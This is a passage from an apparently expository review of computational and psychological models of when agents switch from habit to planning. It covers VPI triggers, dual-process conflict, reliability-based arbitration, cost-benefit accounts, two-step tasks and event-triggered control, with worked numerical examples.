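Q₂ − q when q is below Q₂, and 0 otherwise.

For any other action, the gain is

q − Q₁ when q is above Q₁, and 0 otherwise.

The value of perfect information, or VPI, is the average of this gain over the cached distribution of q. The agent plans for action a if

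VPI(a) > R̄ × τ,

where R̄ is the average reward per unit of time and τ is the time that planning takes. The right-hand side is the opportunity cost of planning. If the VPI is lower than this, the agent uses the mean cached value. It repeats the test for each action, so it may plan for one and rely on habit for another.

The improvement of 0.45 that the driver could expect from checking route A was an example of VPI.

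Training changes the result by narrowing the distribution. Suppose the driver is instead unsure of the average value of route A, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The VPI is about 0.20. If average reward is 0.1 a minute and planning takes half a minute, the driver gives up 0.05 in reward by planning. This is less than the VPI, so planning is worthwhile. After many more journeys, the standard deviation might be 0.25. The VPI is then about 0.002, and the driver should go by habit. But if route A's mean were 9, the same as route B's, the VPI at this smaller standard deviation would be 0.10, and planning would still be worthwhile.

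The average has an exact formula, so the agent does not need to work through every possible value of q. Keramati and colleagues argue that calculating it should take much less time than planning. They also prove that the rule is approximately optimal if their assumptions hold.

They simulated devaluation after 40 and after 240 training trials. After 40 trials, the VPI was still high enough to trigger planning, and the probability of pressing the lever fell to 50% as soon as the food lost its value. After 240 trials, pressing did not change at first, because the simulated rat had stopped planning at around trial 100. Devaluing the food does not alter cached values, so it could not raise the VPI. The trigger reproduces the behaviour of overtrained rats because it fails to start planning when planning would help.

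Because the lever delivers nothing during the test, the average reward falls, and the simulated rat forgoes less reward by taking time to plan. The cached values of the two available actions also move closer together, which raises the value of perfect information (VPI). Eventually the VPI exceeds the forgone reward, and the rat plans again and stops favouring the lever. ModelDB's *Speed/accuracy trade-off between the habitual and the goal-directed processes* lists an independent implementation that replicates the devaluation simulation.

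The model also predicts response times, which the variance rule does not. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people had to learn by trial and error whether to touch a screen for each of two images. They took longer to begin responding while working out the rule, and again after the experimenters reversed it, but the time they took to complete the movement did not change. In the model, planning occurs during the same two periods, although after a reversal uncertainty takes several trials to rise enough to restart planning. The model also predicts that untrained people's response time will rise in proportion to the number of options, but experiments found that it rises with the logarithm of that number.

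### What planning would reveal

The VPI rule assumes that planning reveals the exact value of an action. This is reasonable for the devaluation test, because the rats have tasted the spoiled food and need only connect it with the lever. It is wrong at the start of an unfamiliar task, when the cached values are very uncertain but the planner has no useful model either. The VPI is then high, so the agent plans when it would do better to try an action and observe the result. Keramati and colleagues expect this unhelpful planning to be brief, since planning makes efficient use of early experience and animals can learn a lot about a new place by looking at it.

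The opposite error can occur when only the planner learns something. Verbal instructions, for example, may help a person plan much better without changing the cached values or the VPI. The trigger depends on what information the habit system lacks, regardless of whether planning can provide it.

Keramati and colleagues proposed an experiment to test this assumption. A rat first learns to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze, but is trained so briefly that it still plans. The experimenter then places it directly in that arm several times, with food appearing at random or not at all. This should make the planner's estimate less certain without affecting the cached value of turning at the junction. If the VPI rule is right, the rat will keep planning when it returns to the junction. Under the variance rule, the added uncertainty could make it switch to habit.

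The theories also make different predictions about a rat choosing between two levers when one gives a much better food than the other. After extensive training, the VPI rule predicts habit, because the rat can tell which lever is better without knowing its exact value. The variance rule predicts planning, because the rule does not compare the values of different actions. In the one experiment Keramati and colleagues found with both levers available at once, the foods were about equally attractive and the rats remained sensitive to devaluation. Both theories predict this result, so it does not favor either one. When Keramati and colleagues wrote, no one had tried the maze experiment or a choice between unequal foods.

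Pezzulo and colleagues use a simpler formula and do not assume perfect information. Their value of information for action 1 is

VoI = C / (|Q₁ − Q₂| + ε),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are now the cached values of actions 1 and 2, C is the uncertainty about the value of action 1, and ε is a small number, 0.0001, that prevents division by zero. The agent plans if the VoI exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.5, which stands for the effort and delay of planning. With C = 1 and cached values that differ by 5, the VoI is 0.2 and the agent acts at once. If the values differ by 1, the VoI is about 1 and it plans.

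Planning here means imagining several trips through a maze and recording the reward at the end of each. The agent combines the imagined rewards with the cached value:

new Q = (old Q + C × sum of imagined rewards) / (1 + C × number of trips).

If the cached value is 1, C is 1 and three imagined trips each end in a reward of 5, the new value is (1 + 15) / 4 = 4. Planning improves the cached value without replacing it. When uncertainty is greater, the agent imagines more trips and gives their rewards more weight.

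Although the imagined rewards can be wrong, the agent knows the maze's layout from the start and has to learn only where the rewards are. The VoI formula also has no term for how accurate the imagined trips will be. Like the VPI rule, it treats uncertainty in the cached value as reducible by planning.

In a simulated maze with two successive junctions and one reward worth 5, planning stopped after some experience. When Pezzulo and colleagues moved the reward after 50 trials, planning resumed only after unexpected results had raised C. Random variation in the rewards also raised C. When they made the rewards five times as variable, planning lasted longer, and in a maze where the two main routes were worth 3 and 5, it never stopped. Some of this planning was probably a response to risk, which planning cannot reduce.

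The ratio can also trigger planning when very little is at stake. If the two cached values are equal, the VoI exceeds the threshold whenever C is above 0.00005. Suppose C is 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1. The VoI is then 100, two hundred times the threshold, but even perfect information about the action would improve the choice by only about 0.04. Pezzulo and colleagues recognise that their formula ignores the absolute values of the actions and that a fixed threshold is a simplification. They describe their results on forward sweeps as predictions still to be tested in rats.

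### Conflict between intuitions

Psychologists who study reasoning also ask when slow thinking should begin. Dual-process theory divides thinking into fast intuition (system 1) and slow deliberation (system 2), which is broader than planning and includes doing arithmetic and looking for arguments. De Neys (2022) argues in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that the leading answers fail because they assume that some responses are available only to deliberation.

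In the traditional account, system 2 monitors system 1 and intervenes when their answers conflict. But system 2 must already be active to produce an answer that can conflict with the intuitive one. Adding a third system to compare the answers does not help, because it also needs system 2's answer. De Neys describes this as an infinite regress. Running both systems all the time would avoid the regress, but it wastes effort, and the fast system must either wait for the slow one or act before their answers can be compared. The same objection applies to the variance rule of Daw and colleagues.

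De Neys's alternative is for system 1 to produce both of the competing answers. Someone who has practised fractions for years may have a quick intuition about which of two ratios is larger, even though the comparison once required deliberation. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and the uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|,

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths. Deliberation starts when U reaches a threshold. Intuitions with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 give a U of 0.9, while strengths of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.3. If there is only one intuition, I₂ is zero, so a single intuition with a strength of 0.8 gives 0.2. With no intuition at all, U is 1 and the person has to deliberate.

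U also determines when deliberation stops. Thinking may weaken one of the intuitions, and when the gap in strength between the two is wide enough to bring U below the threshold, the person answers. Deliberation can also prolong itself, because if someone looks for an argument for the stronger intuition and doesn't find one, that intuition weakens, the two become closer in strength, and U rises.

The main evidence comes from comparing problems in which two intuitions should conflict with similar problems in which they should agree. In one task, people try to draw a red marble from either a small tray with 1 red marble out of 10 or a large tray with 9 out of 100. The small tray offers the better chance, but the large one contains more red marbles. In the version without conflict, the large tray has 11 red marbles, so it offers both more red marbles and the better chance. People who answer conflict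 problems incorrectly are usually slower and less confident than they are on the matching problems without conflict. The effect persists when they have to answer quickly or keep something else in mind, which should limit deliberation. A few studies did not find the effect.

In other experiments, participants answer each question twice. They first give the answer that comes to mind, often under time pressure and while remembering something unrelated, and then think for as long as they like before answering again. Those whose final answer is correct often gave the same answer the first time. Bago and De Neys found that these participants struggled to justify the quick answer but could usually explain it after deliberating. This suggests that people can reach the correct answer by intuition, without the reasoning that supports it.

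These findings show that people can register a conflict without much deliberation, but not that deliberation begins at a particular value of U. De Neys calls the equation a probable oversimplification, because two intuitions with strengths of 0.1 produce the same uncertainty as two with strengths of 0.9. One suggested correction is to multiply U by both strengths. This gives 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong pair, but it also gives zero when there is only one intuition or none. An unfamiliar problem would then never trigger deliberation, although De Neys considers it the clearest case for deliberating.

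### The commentaries and the reply

In one of the 34 commentaries published with the article, Dewey questioned what the two-answer experiments establish and argued that one can coherently hold that some responses become available for selection only through deliberation. De Neys replied that intuition can produce the answers usually credited to deliberation, but does not always do so. De Neys also concedes in the article that no time limit can completely exclude deliberation, because there is no agreed point at which intuition ends and deliberation begins.

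Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek asked whether quick correct answers reflect logic. People might instead be responding to a surface feature, such as repeated wording, that happens to accompany valid arguments. A trigger based on such a cue would fail wherever the cue didn't match the logic. De Neys thinks it unlikely that people have picked up an accidental cue in so many different areas, and expects practice to preserve at least part of the original reasoning. In his reply he treats this as a question for experiments, and in his article he acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that practice creates these intuitions.

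Several commentators preferred a different signal. Low, Butterfill and Michael suggested processing fluency, or how easily an answer comes to mind. On their account, people deliberate when thinking feels difficult. De Neys objected that this doesn't explain why it feels difficult. If a wrong answer feels less fluent because a better one is competing with it, conflict between intuitions is still what triggers deliberation.

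Lee and Morewedge offered evidence from anchoring, the tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen. People who considered a wider range of possible values, a sign of greater uncertainty, did not give more accurate answers. De Neys replied that accuracy is a poor measure of deliberation, because people may spend the extra time defending their first answer, and proposed looking at response times as well. This is a fair point about the experiment, but it also means that the theory allows for deliberation that doesn't improve the answer. If the goal is to save effort, a trigger that starts such deliberation is producing false alarms.

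De Neys accepts that the mechanism doesn't catch every error. If the correct intuition is very weak, U stays below the threshold and the person gives the dominant wrong answer without further thought. An overtrained rat would be an extreme case. It would have a strong tendency to press the lever and no rival response, so its U would be low however unpleasant the food had become.

Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023), in *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, argue that the model omits what psychologists already know about how confidence regulates mental effort. De Neys agreed that the account of stopping was incomplete, since a person who cannot resolve a conflict must eventually give up even if U remains high. One option, from Ackerman's earlier work, is a standard of confidence that falls the longer a person thinks. Another is to include the value of other things the person could be doing.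 Pennycook asked whether that value affects the decision to start deliberating or only the decision to continue. De Neys replied that if it affects the decision to start, system 1 must be able to supply it, perhaps from stored estimates of how worthwhile past deliberation has been.

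## Choosing between habit and planning from recent prediction errors

An agent can also easily store a record of how wrong each controller has recently been. In 2014, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty proposed in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning* that the brain keeps one such record for habit and one for planning, and gives more control to whichever has been predicting better. Learning already produces prediction errors, so keeping these records adds only a little arithmetic, whereas the variance rule can compare the controllers only after planning.

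### Scoring the two controllers

The habit system's score comes from reward prediction errors, and the planner's comes from state prediction errors. A state prediction error is 1 minus the probability that the agent's model gave to the state that followed, so the agent can calculate it by looking up one probability, without searching ahead. Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, had already linked reward errors to model-free learning and state errors to model-based learning.

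Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, describe the scoring as a convenient stand-in for uncertainty. After each outcome, the agent updates Ω, a running average of the size of its errors:

change in Ω = η(|δ| − Ω),

where δ is the latest prediction error and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average responds. The reliability is then

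χ = (δmax − Ω) / δmax,

where δmax is the largest possible error. A controller that is never wrong has a reliability of 1.

Suppose δmax is 1 and η is 0.2, and the driver's journeys have gone much as expected for weeks, so that Ω is 0.1. The habit system's reliability is then 0.90. Roadworks begin, and the next three journeys each produce an error of 0.8. The first raises Ω by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.14, to 0.24, and reliability falls to 0.76. Reliability is 0.65 after the second journey and 0.56 after the third. A fourth such journey would bring it below 0.5.

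This delay adds to the one that affects every signal based on outcomes. A larger η shortens the added delay. With η = 0.5, a single error of 0.8 lowers reliability from 0.90 to 0.55, about as far as three such errors do with η = 0.2. But a chance delay, such as a funeral procession, would then lower reliability about as much as three days of roadworks do with the smaller η. Even with η = 0.2, one chance delay lowers reliability to 0.76, and it takes five ordinary journeys, each with an error of 0.1, to bring it back above 0.85.

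Lee and colleagues used the running average only for the habit system. They estimated the planner's reliability by Bayesian inference from the history of state prediction errors, according to *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, which applies their model to obsessive-compulsive disorder. Geerts and colleagues use the running average for both systems, as do the examples below.

### From scores to control

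The two reliabilities do not pick a winner at each choice. They set the rates at which control passes from one system to the other. If P is the planner's weight, between 0 and 1, then

rate of change of P = α(1 − P) − βP.

Here α is the rate at which control moves from habit to planning, and β is the rate at which it moves back. Each depends on the reliability of the system that is losing control:

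α = A / (1 + e^(Bχ)), where χ is the reliability of the habit system,

and β has the same form, with its own constants and the planner's reliability. When habit has been predicting well, α is small and control hardly leaves it. If neither reliability changes, P settles at α / (α + β).

The table covers the driver's three bad journeys. It uses invented constants, A = 1 and B = 3 for both rates, and assumes that the planner's reliability stays at 0.8, which makes β 0.083. P starts at the level it settled at during the calm weeks, and the driver updates it once after each journey.

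| Bad journeys so far | Ω for habit | Habit's reliability | α | Planner's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.063 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.125 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.158 | 0.52 |

After three journeys, the planner's weight has moved less than halfway to 0.65, the value it would eventually reach if the habit system's reliability stayed at 0.56. The weight lags behind the average, which itself lags behind the errors.

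The agent then acts on a weighted average of the two estimates, P × planned value + (1 − P) × cached value. Suppose the driver's cached value for route A is 9.5, but the planner infers from last month's notice that the road is shut and assigns the route a value of 0. Both systems assign route B a value of 9. With P = 0.43, the weighted value of route A is 0.57 × 9.5 = 5.4, so the driver takes B even though habit has the larger weight. Any planning weight above about 0.05 would have changed the choice from A to B.

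For that to happen, the planner must already have produced its value. The reliability scores take little effort to maintain, but the model as Lee and colleagues specified it never switches planning off. Kim and colleagues, who extended the model, acknowledge this. They kept the planner running because they found no sign in people's choices that habit had taken over completely, as it would if planning had stopped. They suspect that planning does eventually stop outside the laboratory, since otherwise relying on habit would save no effort. An engineer could use the habit system's score as a trigger by starting the planner only when reliability falls below, say, 0.6. In the example, the planner could then stay idle until after the third bad journey.

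These equations have no separate term for the effort of planning, which can enter only through constants that may favour one system. Geerts and colleagues show why this matters by simulating an experiment by Packard and McGaugh. Rats in that experiment learned to find food in one arm of a cross-shaped maze, always starting from the same place. When the experimenters started them from the opposite arm, most rats tested early in training went to where the food had been, but after long training most made the turn they had practised, which now led away from it. In the simulation, the system that represents the maze's layout starts out more reliable because the rats have explored the maze before any food appears. As training continues, reward errors shrink and the habit system becomes about as reliable. The simulated rat then switches to habit because the model has a built-in bias towards the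 system that needs less computation.

### Evidence from brain scans

Lee and colleagues tested their model on people in a brain scanner. *Researchers ID a brain mechanism that weighs decisions* (Fesenmaier, 2014) describes the task. Participants moved through a series of on-screen rooms containing red, yellow or blue coins. After practising, they learned at the start of each round which colour they could exchange for money. They then chose left or right twice and kept only the coins in the last room. When the valuable colour changes, a cached value based on the old colour is misleading, so these rounds favour planning. In other rounds every colour counted, and a participant could do well by repeating what had worked before. The experimenters also varied the probability of getting from one room to another, which made state prediction errors larger or smaller.

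The model that best matched the choices and brain activity in Lee and colleagues' comparison had a habit system and a planning system, with the reliability of each estimated from its own prediction errors. Activity in two regions at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, tracked these reliabilities. Kim and colleagues later found the same reliability signals in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, where activity was most closely related to the reliability of whichever system was more reliable at the time.

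The connection between these frontal regions and the posterior putamen, an area that is active when the habit system is expected to be calculating values, changed according to which system was more reliable. Lee and colleagues found no such change in the connections to regions involved in planning. O'Doherty suggested that habit may be the default and that the frontal regions bring in planning by suppressing habit. If so, the brain has something close to a trigger, but it allows the planner to influence behavior without necessarily starting the planner's calculations.

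Brain scans can show only that activity in a region correlates with a quantity in the model, and some other quantity that follows recent errors could produce the same correlation. Interfering with the region is a stronger test. *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports an experiment that passed a weak electric current through the scalp over the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Excitatory and inhibitory stimulation shifted people's choices between habit and planning in opposite directions, and also changed how often people switched between the two. Both effects depended on whether the task favoured habit or planning at that moment, so the region probably does more than push behaviour in one fixed direction.

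The same error signals have also appeared in other samples. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* fitted an arbitration model to data from 63 people and scanned 28 of them. State prediction errors again correlated with activity in the insula and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and reward prediction errors with activity in the ventral striatum.

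### When the task is both unpredictable and complex

Reliability measures how well a controller has predicted, but a planner can predict well and still take too much effort to use. Kim and colleagues therefore varied the difficulty of planning separately from the predictability of the task. Twenty-four adults took part, 22 of them in a scanner. Each trial began by showing the values of silver, red and blue tokens, which changed randomly between trials. Participants then made two choices in a row to reach a token. In some blocks, each choice led to its usual destination with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1. In others, both probabilities were 0.5. The second choice had either two or four options. Blocks lasted only three to seven trials, and nobody told participants the probabilities.

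Kim and colleagues measured how closely each person's choices matched those of an ideal planner with full knowledge of the task, after adjusting for the number of options. They also fitted 117 versions of the arbitration model. In the version that fitted best, extra options raised α, the rate of moving from habit to planning. Kim and colleagues had expected extra options to push people towards habit, because there is more to work out. The best-fitting version doubles α when there are four options. For the driver after three bad journeys, this would raise the level that the planner's weight is approaching from 0.65 to 0.79.

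Unpredictable transitions moved people towards habit, as the reliability account predicts. When transitions were unpredictable and there were four options, the extra options no longer increased planning much, and people fell back on habit. Kim and colleagues suggest that people plan more as a problem gets harder, until planning no longer improves the result enough to justify the effort.

The evidence for this last effect is suggestive. The researchers infer the planner's weight by fitting a model, and the interaction between unpredictability and complexity in that weight was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039). The match with the ideal planner showed a much clearer interaction (p < 0.0001), but it measures how good the choices were and only indirectly how people made them. Kim and colleagues point out that extra options also affect habit, because a person who divides the same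 number of trials among four buttons learns less about each one. The number of options is therefore an imperfect measure of planning effort.

The short blocks are another limitation. Kim and colleagues made the task change quickly so that shifts in control would be frequent enough for the scanner to detect. They expect these shifts to be slower in daily life, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long someone who has followed a habit for years would take to start planning again.

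### Surprise can reduce planning

A surprise trigger starts planning when an action leads somewhere unexpected. But in Lee and colleagues' model, the same event is a large state prediction error, which lowers the planner's reliability and raises β, so control moves towards habit. Geerts and colleagues likewise predict from their version that less predictable transitions lead to more habit.

Suppose a diversion sends the driver through unfamiliar streets that take no longer than the old ones. The journey time is as expected, so the habit system's reliability stays at 0.90. The planner makes a state prediction error of 0.95 on each of three mornings, and its reliability falls from 0.80 to 0.43. With the same constants as before, the level its weight is moving towards drops from 0.43 to 0.23. A trigger set at a state prediction error of 0.9 would have started planning on all three mornings.

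Relying less on the planner is reasonable if its map is wrong, because a plan built on a wrong map can be worse than a habit that still works. The case is weaker when the same change has spoiled the habit too. If a closed road causes equally large prediction errors in both systems and their constants are the same, both reliabilities fall together and the planner's weight moves towards one half. A driver who had been relying mainly on habit would then plan more, while one who had been relying mainly on planning would plan less. The scores compare how badly each controller has done, but they don't measure whether working through the problem again would help.

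Recent prediction errors also include randomness that the planner already knows about. If a choice leads to its usual destination with probability 0.9, a planner that knows this exactly still has an average state error of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and so a reliability of 0.82. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, its average error and its reliability are both 0.5, although its model is perfect. This does little harm at the first choice in Kim and colleagues' task when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, because either button leads to the same two places equally often and planning cannot improve on a guess. But if one button gives 10 or nothing with equal probability, and another gives 4 or nothing with equal probability, the transitions are just as random, and a planner can still work out that the first button is worth 5 and the second 2.

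Random rewards cause the same problem for habit. If a reward of 1 arrives on 80% of trials, the correct cached value is 0.8, but it still produces an average absolute error of 0.32 that learning cannot remove. A reliability threshold would have to be below the level that each task's randomness produces, and the agent would need to learn that level.

### Which score fits best

The absolute size of recent errors is only one possible score. Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, compared it with three others by reanalysing the choices of 20 monkeys, some of which had damage to the amygdala or the ventral striatum. The monkeys chose between two pictures, shown side by side on a screen, for a chance of juice. In some blocks of 80 trials, a particular picture gave juice more often, and in others a particular side did. The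 better and worse options swapped without warning between trials 30 and 50. In one version of the task, the monkeys could not know at the start of a block whether pictures or sides mattered.

One of the two systems in this study learns the values of pictures, and the other learns the values of sides. Neither plans, so the results are evidence about how the brain arbitrates between systems in general, and they apply only by analogy to when it plans. Models that shifted the balance between the systems from trial to trial fitted the choices better than a model with a fixed balance. Among the shifting models, the best fit came from scoring each system by the value it gave to the chosen option. This score fitted better than the absolute reward prediction error in all groups of monkeys. The other two candidate scores, the difference between the two options' values and their sum, fitted the healthy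 monkeys less well.

Woo and colleagues attribute the advantage to trials where a good choice goes unrewarded. Suppose the better picture pays 80% of the time. The picture system values it at 0.8, and the side system, which has nothing useful to learn in this block, values either side at 0.5. When no juice arrives, the picture system's error is 0.8 and the side system's is 0.5, so absolute error favors the side system, even though the picture system has the lower average error over many trials (0.32 against 0.5). If the better picture pays only 60% of the time, the average errors are 0.48 and 0.5, which are almost impossible to tell apart after a few trials, while the chosen values, 0.6 and 0.5, differ by more.

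Using this score to choose between habit and planning would be risky. When the food pellets have gone bad, an overtrained rat's cached value for the lever is high and its planned value is low. A rule that chose the system with the higher value would keep the rat pressing the lever.

Amygdala damage affected arbitration more than ventral striatum damage did. In the version of the task where either pictures or sides might matter, healthy monkeys shifted faster towards the system that suited the block than away from it, while monkeys with amygdala damage shifted at about the same rate in both directions. In the fitted model, the monkeys with amygdala damage also began each block with a lower weight on pictures, 0.18 compared with 0.37 in healthy monkeys, and simulations suggested that this low starting weight alone could account for much of their later difficulty. Damage to the ventral striatum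 mainly weakened what the monkeys learned about pictures and left arbitration largely intact. Woo and colleagues conclude that arbitration can continue without the amygdala, which seems to set or preserve the initial balance between the systems. The groups in this version were small, with six healthy monkeys, four with amygdala damage and three with ventral striatum damage.

### What is at stake

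None of these scores accounts for how much a choice matters. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, argue that people weigh the extra reward that planning earns in a task against the effort it takes. They tested this by raising the rewards on some trials and announcing the increase before the first choice. Suppose planning improves the outcome by 0.1 and takes effort worth 0.3. Planning isn't worth the effort, but it becomes worthwhile if the rewards are five times larger, because the improvement is then 0.5. Larger rewards don't make planning worthwhile if it doesn't improve the outcome at all.

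The experiments used two tasks to separate these cases. In the standard two-step task, planning earns no more reward than habit. In the new task, two possible starting situations lead to the same pair of destinations. A planner that finds a good reward from one start can use this knowledge when it next begins from the other, while a habit learner has to discover the reward again, so planning earns more. In the new task, people planned more when the stakes were high, but in the standard task they did not.

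Reliability alone does not predict this. An announcement that rewards are larger changes neither the recent reward errors nor the recent state errors, so both reliability scores and the planner's weight should be unchanged at the person's first choice afterward. A reliability model could let the stakes multiply α, much as Kim and colleagues let the number of options multiply it. But the stakes would then have to matter only in tasks where planning increases reward, and reliability doesn't measure whether it does.

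The cost-benefit account has to explain how people know how much reward planning would bring. Working this out for each choice could itself require planning, which brings back the regress. People could instead remember how much reward habit and planning have each brought in a given kind of task. This takes little effort, but it treats all choices in the task alike except for their stakes.

*When models matter* (2026) provides some support for learned estimates of this kind. Participants first practised a task in which the starting situation either mostly alternated or mostly repeated. A person can do well when the situation repeats by repeating a choice that was just rewarded. When the situation alternates, it helps to know that both starting situations lead to the same destinations. Participants who had practised with more alternation planned more in a later test. However, reliability may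 partly explain this result, because frequent alternation gives cached values more time to go out of date between visits, which would produce larger reward errors and lower the habit system's score during practice.

Both accounts may be partly right. Ding (2025) reports in *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies* that three kinds of prediction error guide arbitration, and treats tests of cost-benefit alternatives as exploratory.

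### Whether two-step tasks separate habit from planning

Most of the human evidence depends on telling habit from planning by people's choices. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the standard two-step task. A person chooses one of two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own second pair of symbols 70% of the time and to the other symbol's pair 30% of the time. The person then chooses from the second pair and may win a reward, whose probability drifts slowly during the experiment.

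The trials that best distinguish habit from planning are those on which an unusual transition leads to a reward. A habit learner repeats the first choice because it was followed by a reward, whereas a planner switches because the other symbol is more likely to lead back to the pair that gave the reward. People's choices fell between these two patterns, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues interpreted as a mixture of habit and planning. Activity in the ventral striatum reflected both kinds of prediction, in about the same proportions as people's choices, although the researchers had expected it to reflect only model-free prediction errors. This counts against the idea of a separate habit system with its own errors, and therefore against scoring that system on those errors.

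Choices that look like planning may instead come from stored forecasts. Geerts and colleagues replaced the planner with a successor representation, which stores a forecast of how often each situation will follow the current one. Combining this forecast with the current worth of each situation gives an action's value without a long search, and it reproduced the planner's pattern in the two-step task. It can do this because the task's transition probabilities never change, so the stored forecast stays accurate. Changing the transitions would distinguish it from a planner. Geerts and colleagues cite an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues in which people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, as one would expect if they were partly relying on stored forecasts.

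Conversely, planning with a mistaken model can look like habit in the standard analysis. A person who wrongly believes that the first symbol itself affects the chance of reward will repeat a rewarded choice after an unusual transition, even if they think carefully every time. To address doubts about whether the task involves habit at all, Ding scans many participants and finds both model-free and model-based learning signals in the striatum. This supports the existence of both signals but does not show which one produced a particular choice.

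Lee and colleagues' coin task and Kim and colleagues' token task avoid some of these problems because the goal keeps changing, and a simple habit cannot follow it. In Kim and colleagues' best-fitting model, however, the habit system keeps a separate set of cached values for each of the three token colours and uses the set for whichever colour is worth most on that trial. Someone with such habits can change course as soon as the goal changes, without working out any consequences. The two reliability scores were only weakly correlated in that experiment (less than 0.3), so they could be distinguished statistically in the scans. It is harder to establish how much of the behaviour that the model attributes to planning involved looking ahead.

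## Replanning when events depart from the plan's predictions

A plan includes a forecast of what should happen at each step. A driver following a route from memory might expect to pass the station after ten minutes. If the station is still not in sight after twenty, the forecast was wrong, and it may be worth looking for another way. Checking takes little effort because the plan already includes the expected time, and the driver only has to compare it with the clock. This kind of trigger determines how long an agent keeps a plan, whereas the gates that choose between a learned policy and a planner determine whether it plans at all.

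### Interrupting work in progress

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described the central nervous system as a serial processor that has to serve many needs in an environment with unpredictable threats and opportunities. He argued that it therefore needs one mechanism that ends work on a goal, so that no single goal takes up all of the processor's time, and another that interrupts current work when something urgent comes up. Simon noted that the interrupting mechanism has the properties people usually attribute to emotion.

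Yu and Dayan's 2005 model linked noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine) to doubt about which cue to trust. In 2006 they proposed that brief bursts of noradrenaline signal unexpected changes of state within a familiar task, and they compared these bursts to computer interrupts. An interrupt suspends the running program so that the processor can deal with an event, such as a timer running out or a message arriving. Higher-level programs specify which interrupts may take control.

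*Phasic norepinephrine is a neural interrupt signal for unexpected events* (2019) tested this proposal with rapid sequences of tones in which a regular pattern either abruptly broke down or emerged. The study used pupil size as an indirect measure of noradrenaline and reports that the results support an interrupt signal. The Picower Institute at MIT describes a study of mice in which the locus coeruleus, which produces noradrenaline, encoded unexpected events, and noradrenaline helped the brain learn from surprising outcomes. The mouse result supports a link between noradrenaline and surprise more than a link with replanning, because an interrupt has to change what the animal is doing now as well as improve its later choices.

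An agent could instead reconsider its plan on a fixed schedule. In 1991 Kinny and Georgeff simulated agents in a grid world where targets appeared and disappeared, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on when people should reconsider their intentions. Bold agents finished each plan before making another, and cautious agents reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better than the cautious ones when the world changed slowly, but worse when it changed fast. An agent that doesn't know how fast its world will change might do better with a trigger, which can start replanning more often when more goes wrong.

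### Event-triggered control

Control engineers have a version of the interrupt that comes with a mathematical guarantee. A digital controller measures the state of a machine, calculates a command such as a motor force, and holds that command until the next calculation. Many controllers recalculate at regular intervals, but an event-triggered controller waits until a measured quantity reaches a threshold. *Dynamic Triggering Mechanisms for Event-Triggered Control* (2013) restates a rule that Tabuada published in 2007, which is to recalculate as soon as

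γ(‖e‖) = σα(‖x‖).

Here ‖x‖ is the machine's distance from its target state, and e is the difference between its state at the last calculation and its state now. The function α gives the rate at which the controller would correct the machine if its measurement were up to date. The function γ gives the most that an error of a given size could take away from that correction. The engineer chooses a value of σ between 0 and 1. Until the trigger fires, the error can cancel at most a fraction σ of the correction, so the machine keeps approaching its target.

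In simple systems, the rule amounts to recalculating when the error in the last measurement reaches a fixed fraction of the current distance from the target. Suppose a machine drifts away from its target at 1 metre per second for every metre of distance, and the controller pushes it back at 2 metres per second for every metre it last measured. The machine always moves closer as long as the measurement is wrong by less than half the true distance. If the trigger is set at a quarter, a machine that starts 1 metre away receives a new command after 0.18 seconds, when it is 0.8 metres away and the old measurement is wrong by 0.2 metres. It receives the next command 0.18 seconds later, at 0.64 metres.

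The interval between commands stays at 0.18 seconds in this example, so a clock set to that interval would have issued exactly the same commands. The trigger does better than a clock only if something irregular happens, such as a gust of wind that pushes the machine off course between ticks. Engineers also have to check that the interval can't shrink towards zero, because no controller could keep up with a trigger that fired faster without limit.

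The guarantee also depends on knowing γ, the limit on how much harm an error can do. An engineer may be able to derive γ from a machine's equations, but a neural network trained to predict the machine's behaviour usually has no known bound on its errors, so a trigger that relies on its predictions loses the guarantee.

### Waiting for evidence to accumulate

Adding up evidence over time makes a trigger less sensitive to brief glitches, much as the running average behind a reliability score does. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, use this method to explain when people brake or swerve. Every 0.2 seconds, their simulated driver predicts what another vehicle might do and how its own current plan would turn out. It then updates a running total:

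Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + λεₜ,

where εₜ measures how unsuitable the current plan looks and λ sets how quickly the total grows. While E is below 1, the simulated driver keeps its plan and adds one action to the end. When E reaches 1, it searches for a completely new plan.

Schumann and colleagues use "surprise" for ε, the gap between the best outcome the driver could hope for and the outcome the current plan is likely to produce. Unlike Shannon surprise, ε depends on what the driver wants, which is to keep its speed, stay in its lane, avoid harsh braking or steering and, above all, avoid a collision. An improbable but harmless sight, such as the vintage car at the kerb, therefore adds nothing to the total.

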